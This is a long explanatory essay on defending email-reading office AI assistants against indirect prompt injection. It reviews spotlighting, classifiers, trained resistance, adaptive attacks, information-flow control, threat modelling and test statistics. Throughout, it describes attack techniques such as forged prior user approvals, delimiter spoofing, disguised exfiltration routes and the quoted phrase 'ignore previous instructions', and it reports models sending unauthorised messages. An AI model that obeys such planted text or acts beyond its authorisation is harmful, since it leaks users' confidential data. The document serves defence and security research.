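Developers can use the system prompt, their standing instructions to the model, to warn it to ignore any orders in emails and documents. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports that such a warning made almost no difference when tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo against attacks that succeeded about 60% of the time.

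The team, from Microsoft, proposed changing the outside text itself so that the model could recognise it. Spotlighting has three versions:

- Delimiting puts a symbol at each end of the text, as in "@@The new price is 12 euros@@".
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, as in "The^new^price^is^12^euros".
- Encoding rewrites the text in a code such as base64, which turns "Hansen" into "SGFuc2Vu".

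The system prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text.

Hines and colleagues tested three defences on 1,000 documents they had generated, each with an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiting roughly halved the attacks' success rate. Datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1% for summaries and left it at 8% for question answering. Encoding reduced it to 0% for summaries and 1.8% for question answering, but the model made decoding mistakes that spoiled its other work, so the team recommended encoding only for stronger models such as GPT-4.

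These results were good, but they came from testing one crude attack that the team had chosen beforehand. Anyone who learns the delimiter can put it in an email and make the outside text seem to end early. The team advised developers to assume that attackers have read the whole system prompt, and suggested varying the marks at random.

### Classifiers

Microsoft trained its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known attacks in several languages and keeps updating it. When Prompt Shields flags a prompt, the application has to block it or respond in some other way. The email used in the EchoLeak attack got past Microsoft's classifier because it read like a request to a colleague.

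*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that showed how often people can write such emails. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. Each wrote an email, and a simulated user then asked the assistant for a summary or asked it a question. The attacker won if the assistant sent a specified message to a specified address. In the hardest version, the message had to include a profit forecast from another email. The attackers knew in general how the defences worked and were not penalised for failed attempts.

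Fewer than 1% of the 371,000 emails in the first phase succeeded. The assistant tried to send mail in response to about 19% of the emails that the defences detected, but only 4% of those they missed. Disguising an instruction evidently made it less effective as well as harder to detect, which helps the defender even when the classifier misses the email.

However, the success rate per email doesn't show how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. In the hardest version, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat the text classifier, 53% beat Spotlighting, and 44% beat TaskTracker, which looks for changes in the model's internal state after it reads an email. A smaller share, 32%, beat a second language model that the organisers had prompted to look for injections, and 17% beat all the defences together. Successful teams needed an average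 of 89 attempts against the classifier and 506 against the second model. In the next phase, which had stronger defences, no team beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later reran the detectors on every email that had made an assistant send mail. The newer version of Microsoft's text classifier caught 68% of those from the first phase and 49% of those from the second. The second language model caught 99.4% and 96.5%, but running a full model on each email costs much more. The organisers had set the detectors to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails, but at 5%, an employee who receives 100 harmless emails a day would still get five false alarms.

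Some attacks cannot be recognised from the email alone. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version falsely claimed the company had already authorised the assistant to reply, and the other said an automated reply would be fine. They then measured how often each of two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier, rated an email with the false claim as more suspicious than one without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and the classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59.

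Emails that claim the user's permission are a hard test for a tool that Meta built to recognise phrases typical of injections. But a classifier that sees only the email cannot check such a claim, because its truth depends on what the user has allowed.

### Models trained to resist

Developers also train models to keep to the user's request when the text they process contains a different one. This has worked well against familiar attacks. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 935 ordinary injections from AgentDojo against GPT-5.2 without extra defences, and only 0.2% succeeded.

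GPT-5 followed at most 0.2% of injections on the usual tests, but when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from the contest, it followed 22.8%, even with its reasoning setting on high. GPT-5 mini followed 47%, and Meta SecAlign, an open model that its developers trained specifically against prompt injection, followed 32%. The team then had GPT-5.4 write 500 new emails using techniques from the contest, without refining any of them. GPT-5.4-mini followed 18% and GPT-5.2 followed 2%, so newer models seem better at resisting injections, at least on an attacker's first attempt.

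Training against blatant attacks can also make other mistakes more common. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an assistant whose system prompt allowed replies that the user had authorised. The user asked only for a summary of an email, but the email falsely claimed permission to reply. Llama 3.3 70B replied in 54% of cases, and SecAlign, which is based on it, replied in 88%. SecAlign's training may not have prepared it for conditional permission.

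### When the attacker adapts

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that tests with a fixed list of attacks are misleading, because a real attacker studies the defence and changes the attack. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each of 12 published defences with a program that proposes a text, scores the result and revises the text. They also held a contest with more than 500 people.

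Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting let through about 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but over 95% under the adaptive attack. SecAlign's failure rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four classifiers, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts presented the malicious step as a prerequisite for finishing the user's task, which is also how Cato got past Copilot's refusal. On a selected set of cases, the program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time.

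The team gave its attackers a lot of computing power, and in the tests of classifiers the attacking program could see the classifier's confidence score. The team tested whether each defence could be beaten but did not measure how much work that takes. A criminal outside Microsoft gets less feedback, although Cato's agents managed with only Copilot's refusals as feedback.

In 2026, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had authorised it only to read. Their unrefined attack emails made it send a message in 0.67% of cases. After another copy of the same model rewrote the emails, with up to 15 attempts in each of three separate runs, the assistant sent a message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The attacker could read the assistant's system prompt. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user giving permission and quote it in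 the email as part of the thread. The rewritten emails, unchanged, also worked in 63% of cases against GPT-5.4, 89% against GPT-5.2 and 93% against Gemini 3 Pro.

Vendors have released stronger models since then, which may do better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, tested in coding environments. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had been an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would have succeeded in about 99% of cases (1 − 0.953^100). The lower figure suggests that attacks succeeded quickly in some cases and almost never in others.

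Another kind of detector tries to identify the instructions the model is about to follow. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that makes the model list the instructions it intends to follow while it reasons. Software then checks where each instruction came from, and if the source is outside text, it raises an alarm or removes the passage. Against an attacker who adapted to the defence, this cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8.5% on one open model and from 72.6% to 10.9% on another, with almost no loss of completed tasks. The defence is still probabilistic, because it depends on the model listing its intentions accurately.

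### Why some errors cannot be trained away

Suppose an email from Hansen says that the head of purchasing has agreed to share the manufacturer's price limit, and the assistant has no way to check whether this is true. Let *p* be the probability that it sends the figure. The attack succeeds with probability *p* if the claim is false, and the assistant wrongly refuses with probability 1 − *p* if the claim is true. The assistant sees the same email in both cases, so *p* must be the same in both, and training that makes one error less likely makes the other more likely by the same amount.

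Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a version of this, but they note that the proof does not show that such indistinguishable cases will always exist, because that depends on what the assistant can verify. An assistant that can ask the head of purchasing, or check a cryptographic signature, has more evidence than the email alone. The result therefore supports giving assistants ways to verify requests as much as it shows a limit on models.

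Users can also reduce the number of doubtful cases by stating limits. In another experiment by the two researchers, a colleague's message combined a permitted request with one the user had not approved, which was to write to an outside contact. No attacker was involved, but GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

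### Resisting an instruction by losing it

An assistant can avoid obeying instructions in an email by ignoring part of the email, and most tests count that as a success. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces a test that distinguishes ignoring inserted text from treating it as data. In one example, the user wants a list of all the universities in a document, and somebody has inserted a question asking which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the insertion answers "California", one that ignores it leaves Stanford out, and one that treats it as data correctly adds Stanford to the list.

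The team tested 48 combinations of models, settings and defences on 1,168 such examples. They defined security as the share of cases in which the model did not obey the insertion, and fidelity as the share in which the model did not ignore the insertion. No combination scored high on both. Llama 3.3 70B had 96.5% fidelity but only 47.8% security. With SecAlign's training, the same model reached 99.3% security, but its fidelity fell to 71.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 had 85.2% security and 67.7% fidelity, and GPT-5.4 Mini had 61.6% security and 89.9% fidelity.

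In a smaller test with tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 resisted all the attacks, but their fidelity ranged from 53.2% to 72.6%. A purchasing department would notice such losses, since suppliers' emails contain many important instructions, such as which customer number to quote. The test used fixed insertions, so the models would probably resist fewer attacks from someone who adapts.

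Hermon and colleagues also work out when a system should drop a suspicious passage. Let α be the probability that the passage is an attack, *C*sec the cost of obeying an attack and *C*fid the cost of losing an honest passage. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of α*C*sec, and dropping it costs (1 − α)*C*fid. Dropping it is cheaper when

α > *C*fid / (*C*fid + *C*sec).

If a leak does 99 times as much harm as losing a legitimate sentence, the system should drop any text with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. A translation tool should keep nearly everything, because a missing sentence may do more harm than an odd one. An office suite both handles data that could leak and translates text, so a single setting would be wrong for at least one of these jobs.

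The trade-off between security and fidelity does not seem to be fixed. The team trained a small SecAlign model further, rewarding it for treating an insertion as data rather than ignoring it. On document editing, which was not in the training, the model handled 80.6% of insertions correctly, up from 43.2%, and still obeyed fewer than 1%. High reasoning settings also raised security by an average of 12.6 percentage points with almost no loss of fidelity.

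### Blocked exits and approval prompts

Microsoft used code to block the image route that Rehberger reported and certain untrusted links, and it says it looks for variants of each reported flaw. EchoLeak and the later Bing attacks showed that such blocks work only on the routes the code covers.

Microsoft leaves the remaining risky actions to the user. Copilot in Outlook, for example, can draft a message, but the user has to send it. Microsoft's developer guidance, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, calls this the last line of defence. The code guarantees that the action waits for the user, but whether users decide correctly depends on what the screen shows and how often they are asked to approve something.

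Choi and colleagues found that approval requests can repeat an attacker's false claims. In their attack on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, a stranger's comment on a software project imitated the format of the maintainer's comments. The agents asked for approval before running the command in the comment, but told the user that the maintainer had recommended it. A careful user would probably have approved. In another test, a monitoring program referred 14 of 108 attacks to a human, but gave the right reason for only one.

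Frequent requests also weaken human approval. A person who wrongly approves one malicious request in ten has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of approving at least one of 20. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) simulated an agent that an attacker fully controls and that keeps asking for approval. With human approval as the only defence, a severe action got through in every simulated episode when the reviewer tired, and in 92.6% of episodes when the reviewer did not.

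The simulation used a formula as its reviewer, so the exact figures mean little. It does support having code refuse clearly forbidden actions before a person sees them, and refuse everything after a set number of requests. Cowork's "Don't ask again" option also reduces the number of requests, but by approving them.

### Information-flow control, with one email

Information-flow control is a method from the 1970s for tracking where data came from and who may see it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual scheme for agents, in which each piece of data has two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other as public or secret. In a more detailed version, the second label lists the people who may read the data. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more cautious value of each label, so a mixture of trusted and untrusted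 text is untrusted.

Suppose the hostile email arrives from Hansen's account. Ordinary code labels it untrusted because it came from outside the tenant. The price note is trusted, and only the purchasing department may read it. When the employee asks for a summary, the assistant combines both, so the summary is untrusted and only the purchasing department may read it. The employee is in that department, so the assistant can display the summary.

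The email then tricks the model into trying to send the price to Hansen. Before the mail tool runs, ordinary code checks the labels and blocks the message because Hansen is not a permitted reader. Next, the model tries to send the false bank details to a colleague in purchasing. The colleague may read the text, so the secrecy label does not stop this message. But the decision to send it depended on untrusted text, and the policy does not allow such text to trigger a message in the employee's name, so the code blocks the message or asks the employee whether to send it. The criminal cannot get round the check by rewording the email, because the check does not depend on the wording.

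Blocking every action that untrusted text could influence would soon stop most work in a simple agent, because everything the model does after an email enters its context depends on untrusted text. One solution, which Willison proposed in 2023, is to use two models, so that the one planning the work never reads the email.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL, a well-known system of this kind. A privileged model turns the user's request into a short Python program before any model reads the outside text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, then reads the email and extracts what the program needs, such as a delivery date. The program stores the date as a variable and passes it on without the privileged model seeing it. A planted instruction can make the date wrong but cannot add a step to the program.

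*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, Microsoft's version, which also tracks labels and hides selected information from the planner. Microsoft presented FIDES that year as groundwork for its next generation of defences, but did not say that Copilot used it.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the general principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful consequences. The paper considers it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model, and recommends building agents for narrower tasks. An agent that only files invoices can follow the principle fairly easily, but this is much harder for a Copilot that searches everything and can act on what it finds.

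The guarantee depends on the labels, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that in the deployed form of FIDES, data that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted. The system also trusts a stranger's text if a user pastes it into their own request. When several agents work together, one CaMeL agent may correctly treat a planted instruction as data but pass it to a second agent, whose planning model reads it as part of its task.

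### What the guarantee costs

CaMeL's developers, quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, report that an agent using it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. FIDES's developers also report a modest loss in performance. Other researchers have measured much larger losses.

Choi and colleagues tested CaMeL and other defences with GPT-5.2 against an attack that gives the model no orders. The attacker's email contains text that imitates the start of a second email, apparently from someone the user trusts. The model treats one email as two and does what the user asked, but with the attacker's data. No step looks out of place, and Meta's classifier detected none of the 108 attacks. The table shows the defences for which the team reports both measures.

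| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the model's training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random strings added to field names, which a forger cannot guess | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which checks each tool call against rules | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

Strict mode also counts indirect influence, as when an untrusted value decides which branch of the program runs. In normal mode, CaMeL let through 23.1% of the attacks because a programming error dropped the label when the quarantined model extracted a value. Only the strict version stopped every attack, but it failed at more than half of the tasks that an unprotected agent could do. That is a serious drawback for a product that vendors sell on the work it saves. The team had also extended CaMeL's rules to cover the final answer, which may explain part of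 the gap between this result and the developers' 77%.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar result from its own runs of CaMeL. With the policy checks on, every attack failed, but CaMeL completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. The paper also reports that a different system, RANDORI, stopped nearly all attacks and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. If others can repeat that result, the drop in completed tasks is due to particular designs and not to information-flow control in general.

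Nearly all of these figures come from fixed attacks, the kind of test that had made Spotlighting look strong. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company developing security tools for agents, therefore tried an adaptive attack on Progent. Progent uses ordinary code to check each tool call, but a language model writes the rules. To try to get that model to permit a malicious action, the team presented the action as routine and already approved.

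Averaged over three kinds of application, standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% of the time with it. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time with Progent. The share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to about 26%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The team used one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a single handwritten attack, which may have been less persuasive than the standard one. They did not test CaMeL or FIDES. A determined attacker would probably look for harm that the rules allow instead of trying to break them.

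In one AgentDojo case, a user asks the agent to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file, which an attacker has changed. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, four separately built systems fail in cases like this. The payment depends on untrusted text, but the user told the agent to follow that text. If the purchasing employee tells an agent to pay Hansen's latest invoice as stated, the policy can either refuse every such payment or let a false account number through, unless somebody confirms the number with Hansen.

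## Threat modelling and testing during development

An agent will stop to ask about an invoice's account number only if its designers foresaw that the number might be false. Software makers try to foresee such problems by following a secure development lifecycle (SDL), a set of security steps required between design and release. In a conventional lifecycle, the team diagrams the system, lists the threats to it, adds input checks, scans the code for known types of mistake, has testers attack the product and asks someone senior to approve it. Engineers developed these steps for software that does only what its programmers wrote. All of them work less well for an assistant that reads mail from other people, though some are easier to fix than others.

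### Diagrams and threat lists

The diagram and the list of threats form a threat model, a structured account of what an attacker could do to the system. Teams often use a data-flow diagram, which shows external entities, processes, data stores and the flows between them. On the website with the order-number box, the visitor is an external entity, the site's code is a process, the database is a data store, and the order number travels along a flow.

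Analysts then add trust boundaries, which are lines between parts of the system that have different privileges. The order number crosses a boundary between the visitor and the code, so the code has to check it. Flows that stay inside a boundary get less attention. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), an analysis of a healthcare system built around a language model, treats every flow across the system's eight boundaries as a possible attack route and assumes that flows within a boundary are secure. That assumption is reasonable if everything inside the boundary comes from a trusted party.

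Many teams identify threats using STRIDE, a checklist of six categories. Kohnfelder and Garg introduced it at Microsoft, which later built it into its SDL, according to *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for a different method. Analysts check which of the six threats could apply to each element of the diagram. The last column of this table applies the categories to an assistant that reads mail.

| Threat | Property it violates | Example in an assistant |
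| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Authentication | An email quotes a forged approval from the user |
| Tampering | Integrity | An email changes what the summary tells the user |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | The log shows only that the user's assistant sent a message |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The answer puts a private figure into an image address |
| Denial of service | Availability | A huge attachment uses up the assistant's computing capacity |
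| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A stranger's text makes use of the employee's access rights |

Anyone who already knows about indirect prompt injection can easily fill in that column, but the checklist does not lead an analyst to the attack. When analysts consider elevation of privilege, they look for a party that could gain rights it should not have. Hansen's staff gain no account or permissions, and Copilot has the employee's rights by design, so an analyst could honestly write "none". *TRACE* similarly criticises STRIDE's categories because they do not show who is acting or whether anyone authorised the action.

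STRIDE also has weaknesses with ordinary software. It produces too many threats for a complicated diagram, depends heavily on the diagram's quality, and does not rank its results. A system with 46 elements gives up to 276 combinations of element and threat category (46 × 6), although analysts usually apply only some categories to each element. A team working through such a list has little time left to look for threats that are not on it.

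### "Summarise my inbox" as a data-flow diagram

Suppose a team draws a data flow diagram for one feature, in which the employee types "Summarise my inbox". The external entities are the sender of an email and the employee. The processes are the mail server, the orchestrator, the model and the app that displays the answer, and the mailbox is a data store. Without the search index, the diagram has eight flows.

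| Flow | From and to | What it carries | Whose words may have shaped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Sender to mail server | An email | The sender's |
| 2 | Mail server to mailbox | The email, after filtering | The sender's |
| 3 | Employee to orchestrator | "Summarise my inbox" | The employee's |
| 4 | Mailbox to orchestrator | Extracts from messages | Those of everyone who wrote to the employee |
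| 5 | Orchestrator to model | Standing instructions, request and extracts | The vendor's, the employee's and every sender's |
| 6 | Model to orchestrator | The summary | Any of these |
| 7 | Orchestrator to app | The summary, with links and images | Any of these |
| 8 | App to web servers | Requests for images | Any of these |

A conventional reviewer would probably draw two boundaries, one around the organisation's tenant and one between the employee's device and the online service. Flow 1 crosses the first, so the mail server checks the message for malware and forged senders. Flow 3 crosses the second, so the employee has to sign in. Flow 4 crosses neither. The orchestrator opens the employee's mailbox using the employee's permissions, so on the diagram this looks like a person reading their own mail.

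In flow 5, the orchestrator joins the vendor's instructions, the employee's request and the extracts into one text, which the diagram shows as a single arrow. Trust boundaries separate boxes, but here the boundary would have to fall inside the arrow, between the end of the employee's request and the first word of Hansen's email, and the model cannot enforce one there. The boundary between the sender and the employee in flows 1 and 3 no longer exists inside the context.

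Any sender may have shaped the model's answer, so the team should treat it as untrusted, as information-flow control does. A corrected diagram would place the model outside the tenant, next to Hansen, and its answer would cross the boundary on the way back in. The app would then have to treat the summary with as much caution as a web page from a stranger. Flow 8 would appear as a route from an outsider's text to an outsider's server, the route EchoLeak used. If the team later adds a tool for sending mail, the corrected diagram would show a stranger writing from the employee's account, where the conventional one would show the employee sending a message.

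Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* calls the software that assembles the prompt "a first-class security boundary" and advises teams to model the system as it actually runs, not the simplified version in the design documents. It also warns that AI systems tend to fail in the gaps between components more than at their most obvious boundaries.

Moving the trust boundary on a diagram takes almost no effort, but the corrected diagram shows untrusted text reaching the output of nearly every feature of an office assistant, because nearly every feature reads mail, files or chats. A diagram that marks nearly every feature as dangerous does not help a team choose what to fix. It is more useful for the team to work out, one data flow at a time, what the assistant's answers can cause the surrounding software to do.

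### Three methods tried on a company's email system

Researchers have proposed threat-modelling methods for AI systems but have rarely tried them on real products. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three of these methods to a system at a small or medium-sized company. The system reads customers' emails and attached PDFs and writes market reports for those customers, using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Like an office assistant, it combines text from outsiders with private records.

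The team compared the results with the 2025 top ten risks for applications built on language models, published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). Nine of the ten risks applied. The STRIDE-based method covered three of them and did not flag prompt injection. The other two methods covered four risks and flagged prompt injection in all four processes where the company used AI.

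None of the three methods covered excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, or improper output handling, in which software uses a model's output without checking it. Those two risks matter most for an assistant that can act, and data leaked in EchoLeak through unsafe output handling. A company using any of these methods would have had some warning that information might leak, but the method would not have prompted it to check what the app did with the model's answer.

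The result may slightly understate how well STRIDE performs. The method based on STRIDE included "evasion", in which an attacker manipulates outside input to change how a model behaves, which is close to prompt injection. The researchers matched threats to OWASP headings themselves and deliberately left out doubtful matches. They also studied only one system, with methods published in 2024, so newer methods may do better.

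Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the exercise and answered a survey. They consistently named prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information as the most valuable findings. Although the developers had already built a system that processes customers' emails with a language model, one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said of data leaking through cloud services that "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The developers gave their highest ratings to ThreatFinderAI, the only method with its own software tool. They asked for checklists, a short training session and a connection to their existing ticketing system.

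A threat checklist works best when the threats stay the same from one product to the next. Checklists have worked in other fields. Specialists have adapted STRIDE for cars, industrial control systems and connected devices, and privacy researchers have a counterpart, LINDDUN. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, concentrates on how threats vary with design choices, such as where the text in a prompt comes from and which resources the model can access. Both can change when an administrator switches on a connector, long after the threat model is finished.

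### Input checks and code scanning

Input validation depends on knowing what valid input looks like. If every order number has eight digits, the code can reject anything else, including SQL typed by a visitor. Business emails have no such fixed format, and a legitimate one can resemble an attack.

Some developers block known bad phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". David C advises them to be wary of this, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. In its developer guidance, Microsoft also describes traditional input validation as insufficient against indirect prompt injection.

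The output is just as open. The order page returns either an order or an error, so its developers know what kinds of page the browser will display. A summary can contain any text the model can produce, including markup in notations the developers have forgotten. They can at least limit what users see, because ordinary code decides what to display. If an app shows summaries as plain text, its developers don't have to worry about links or images, although its users lose some convenience.

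Code scanners can find a flaw only if it is in the code. They look for patterns that have caused trouble before, such as a database command joined to whatever a visitor typed. *Why Threat Modeling is the Best Defense for AI Agents* (2026), published by Snyk, a company that sells such scanners, describes an agent that reads email, takes context from internal documents and drafts replies. The agent's code has no known flaws, and its permissions and tool calls are valid, but a single sentence can compromise it. Snyk has an interest in selling new products for this problem, but its admission that its traditional scanners miss the problem is credible because it sells those too.

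Prompt injection now has its own entry, CWE-1427, in the Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard catalogue of software weakness types. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) uses this entry to link prompt injection to older web attacks, and notes that earlier surveys of web security generally assumed deterministic processing and clear trust boundaries. With a catalogue number, a company can at least record the weakness in the same system as its other flaws. A scanner could also flag every line of code that puts outside text into a prompt, but an office assistant needs such code to work, so the developer would have to dismiss the warning each time.

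It is still worth scanning the code around the model for flaws such as the request forgery in Teams and Bing.

### What a clean test result proves

In a penetration test, testers attack the product with permission and report what worked. When they test a website for SQL injection, they need to try each input only once, because the website will handle it the same way every time unless somebody changes the code. A language model can respond differently to the same email each time, so one failed attack shows only that the attack does not always work.

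Suppose a hostile email succeeds with probability *p* each time an assistant reads it, independently of the other times. The probability that it fails *n* times in a row is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.5%, a team that runs this attack 200 times has about a 37% chance (0.995^200) of seeing every attempt fail. If a criminal then sent the email to 10,000 employees, and each of their assistants read it once, about 50 thefts would succeed.

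The same formula shows how large *p* could still be after a clean test. Suppose we rule out any value of *p* that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If 300 attempted attacks all fail in testing, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the statistical rule of three. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a successful attack.

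The rule also applies to the test of Claude Code that ended with no successes in 720 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as 0.4%. But if repeated attempts at each of the 72 scenarios nearly always ended the same way, the test would amount to only about 72 independent trials, and the limit would rise to about 4%. The correct limit is probably between the two.

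These limits hold only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test. Testers draw on the attacks they know or can think of, while a criminal looks for one that works and then keeps using it. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which more forceful wording, of the kind hackers use, nearly doubled the success rate. Spotlighting stopped nearly all the standard attacks, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks usually beat it. A rule of three calculated from the standard attacks would therefore have given a limit that was too low by a factor of dozens.

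David C suggests using this search to detect the attacker. An attacker will probably need many attempts to refine an attack, so an organisation that logs failed tool calls may notice the early attempts. This should help against an attacker who experiments on the organisation's own assistant. If the attacker refines the email in a separate tenant, only the vendor could see the early attempts, provided it looked for them in its customers' usage.

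A test result also applies only to the combination of model, standing instructions, search system and tools that was tested, and changing any of these can raise or lower *p*. A new model may resist injections better overall and still follow instructions in a particular email that the old one ignored. A software company would not usually replace the database engine under its product every few months without repeating the tests, and replacing a model is at least as large a change.

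Repeating the tests is feasible because software can run them, but the number of runs grows quickly. Microsoft notes that models perform differently across languages, so a good result in English is weak evidence of a good result in Finnish. An assistant with ten features, five ways for text to get in and six languages has 300 combinations to test. Running 300 tests on each takes 90,000 runs per model update, and even if every attack failed, the true success rate in any one combination could still be 1%.

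Testing is more informative if the testers replace the model with a simple script that returns whatever an attacker would want, such as a command to email the price note to Hansen, and check whether the surrounding code blocks it. The code gives the same result each time, so one run of each case is enough. Such a test would have caught EchoLeak only if someone had tried the less common link notation, but the testers could work through the Markdown specification, which is finite. They would also not have to decide how clever a criminal's email might be, because the test assumes the email worked.

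### Signing off a risk that will not go away

At the end of the development lifecycle, a senior person confirms that the team has dealt with its security findings. This works well when each finding is a bug that can be fixed. For an assistant, one finding will always be that a hostile email may steer the model, and the team can only report how much harm that could do.

According to Microsoft's guidance, traditional threat modelling assumes teams can eliminate risks completely, whereas in AI systems the residual risk is "an expected property of non-determinism". But security teams have always signed off some risks that they could not remove, and non-determinism is only part of the problem. If a model responded identically every time, a well-written hostile email would work every time. The more basic reason for the residual risk, which Microsoft's guidance also gives, is that the model takes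 in instructions and data as one stream.

Teams usually rank risks by multiplying the impact of a failure by its likelihood, so a severe but rare failure ends up low on the list. Microsoft points out that a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. Its guidance recommends basing the urgency of a risk on its impact, and the type of response on its likelihood. People can deal with a rare, severe failure case by case, but a frequent one needs an automatic control.

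Teams have reason to distrust risk scores that multiply likelihood by impact, because attackers partly control the likelihood. An assistant may accidentally mix up two suppliers in a summary only once in a million times, but an attacker who finds an email that causes a leak can make a one-in-a-million failure happen every morning. This is a stronger objection than the low likelihood of failure per request, which teams could address by estimating failures per day instead.

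Microsoft also advises teams to decide early what the system must never do. If they cannot defend a feature without unacceptable harm, they should reconsider it rather than accept the risk by default. To follow this advice, an organisation would need someone at sign-off who has the authority to remove a feature and knows which risks the team could not fix.

### Microsoft's "SDL for AI"

In February 2026, thirteen months after Aim reported EchoLeak, Microsoft described where its traditional lifecycle falls short in *Microsoft SDL: Evolving security practices for an AI-powered world*. Microsoft concedes most of the points above. It says AI "dissolves the discrete trust zones assumed by traditional SDL" and makes it harder to enforce sensitivity labels or limit data to its original purpose. Unsafe input can arrive through prompts, plugins, retrieved data, memory and outside services. Teams can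 no longer rely on defining safe input and predictable output, and new models and tools arrive faster than traditional reviews can handle.

Microsoft also admits that its lifecycle did not traditionally cover business processes or user interface design, which it left to business risk experts and usability teams. Risks in AI systems often start in these areas. For example, the designers of an approval preview decide whether the employee sees the email that prompted the message, and a security reviewer who looks only at the code may never question that decision.

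The new version, "SDL for AI", adds guidance and tools in six areas:

- threat modelling for AI
- observability, which means recording enough about the system to see what it is doing
- protection of the assistant's memory
- identities and access rights for agents
- the process for releasing models
- mechanisms for shutting a system down safely

These headings correspond fairly well to the published attacks. Memory protection would address the planted rules that remain after the employee deletes an email, and separate identities for agents would let an investigator distinguish an agent's actions from the employee's. No separate heading covers the routes by which data can leave, although the guidance on threat modelling recommends lists of permitted destinations and checks on output.

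Microsoft says the SDL is "a way of working, not a checklist", because a fixed list of requirements cannot keep up with systems this flexible. That is probably right about the model, but giving up the checklist seems a mistake for the deterministic parts. "Does any server on the image list fetch addresses that a stranger can choose?" is a good checklist item because it has a yes-or-no answer.

The February post promised practical guidance on each area in the following months, and Microsoft has since published some of it. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* tells teams to document data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions during design, and to map how the system builds prompts, uses memory and asks for approval. It lists drawbacks, including slower responses, more complex development and the work of reviewing logs. Its measures of success include whether teams pair each AI-specific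 risk with a clear mitigation instead of only documenting it, and whether they detect misuse through logs rather than mainly through users' complaints.

### What the standards ask for

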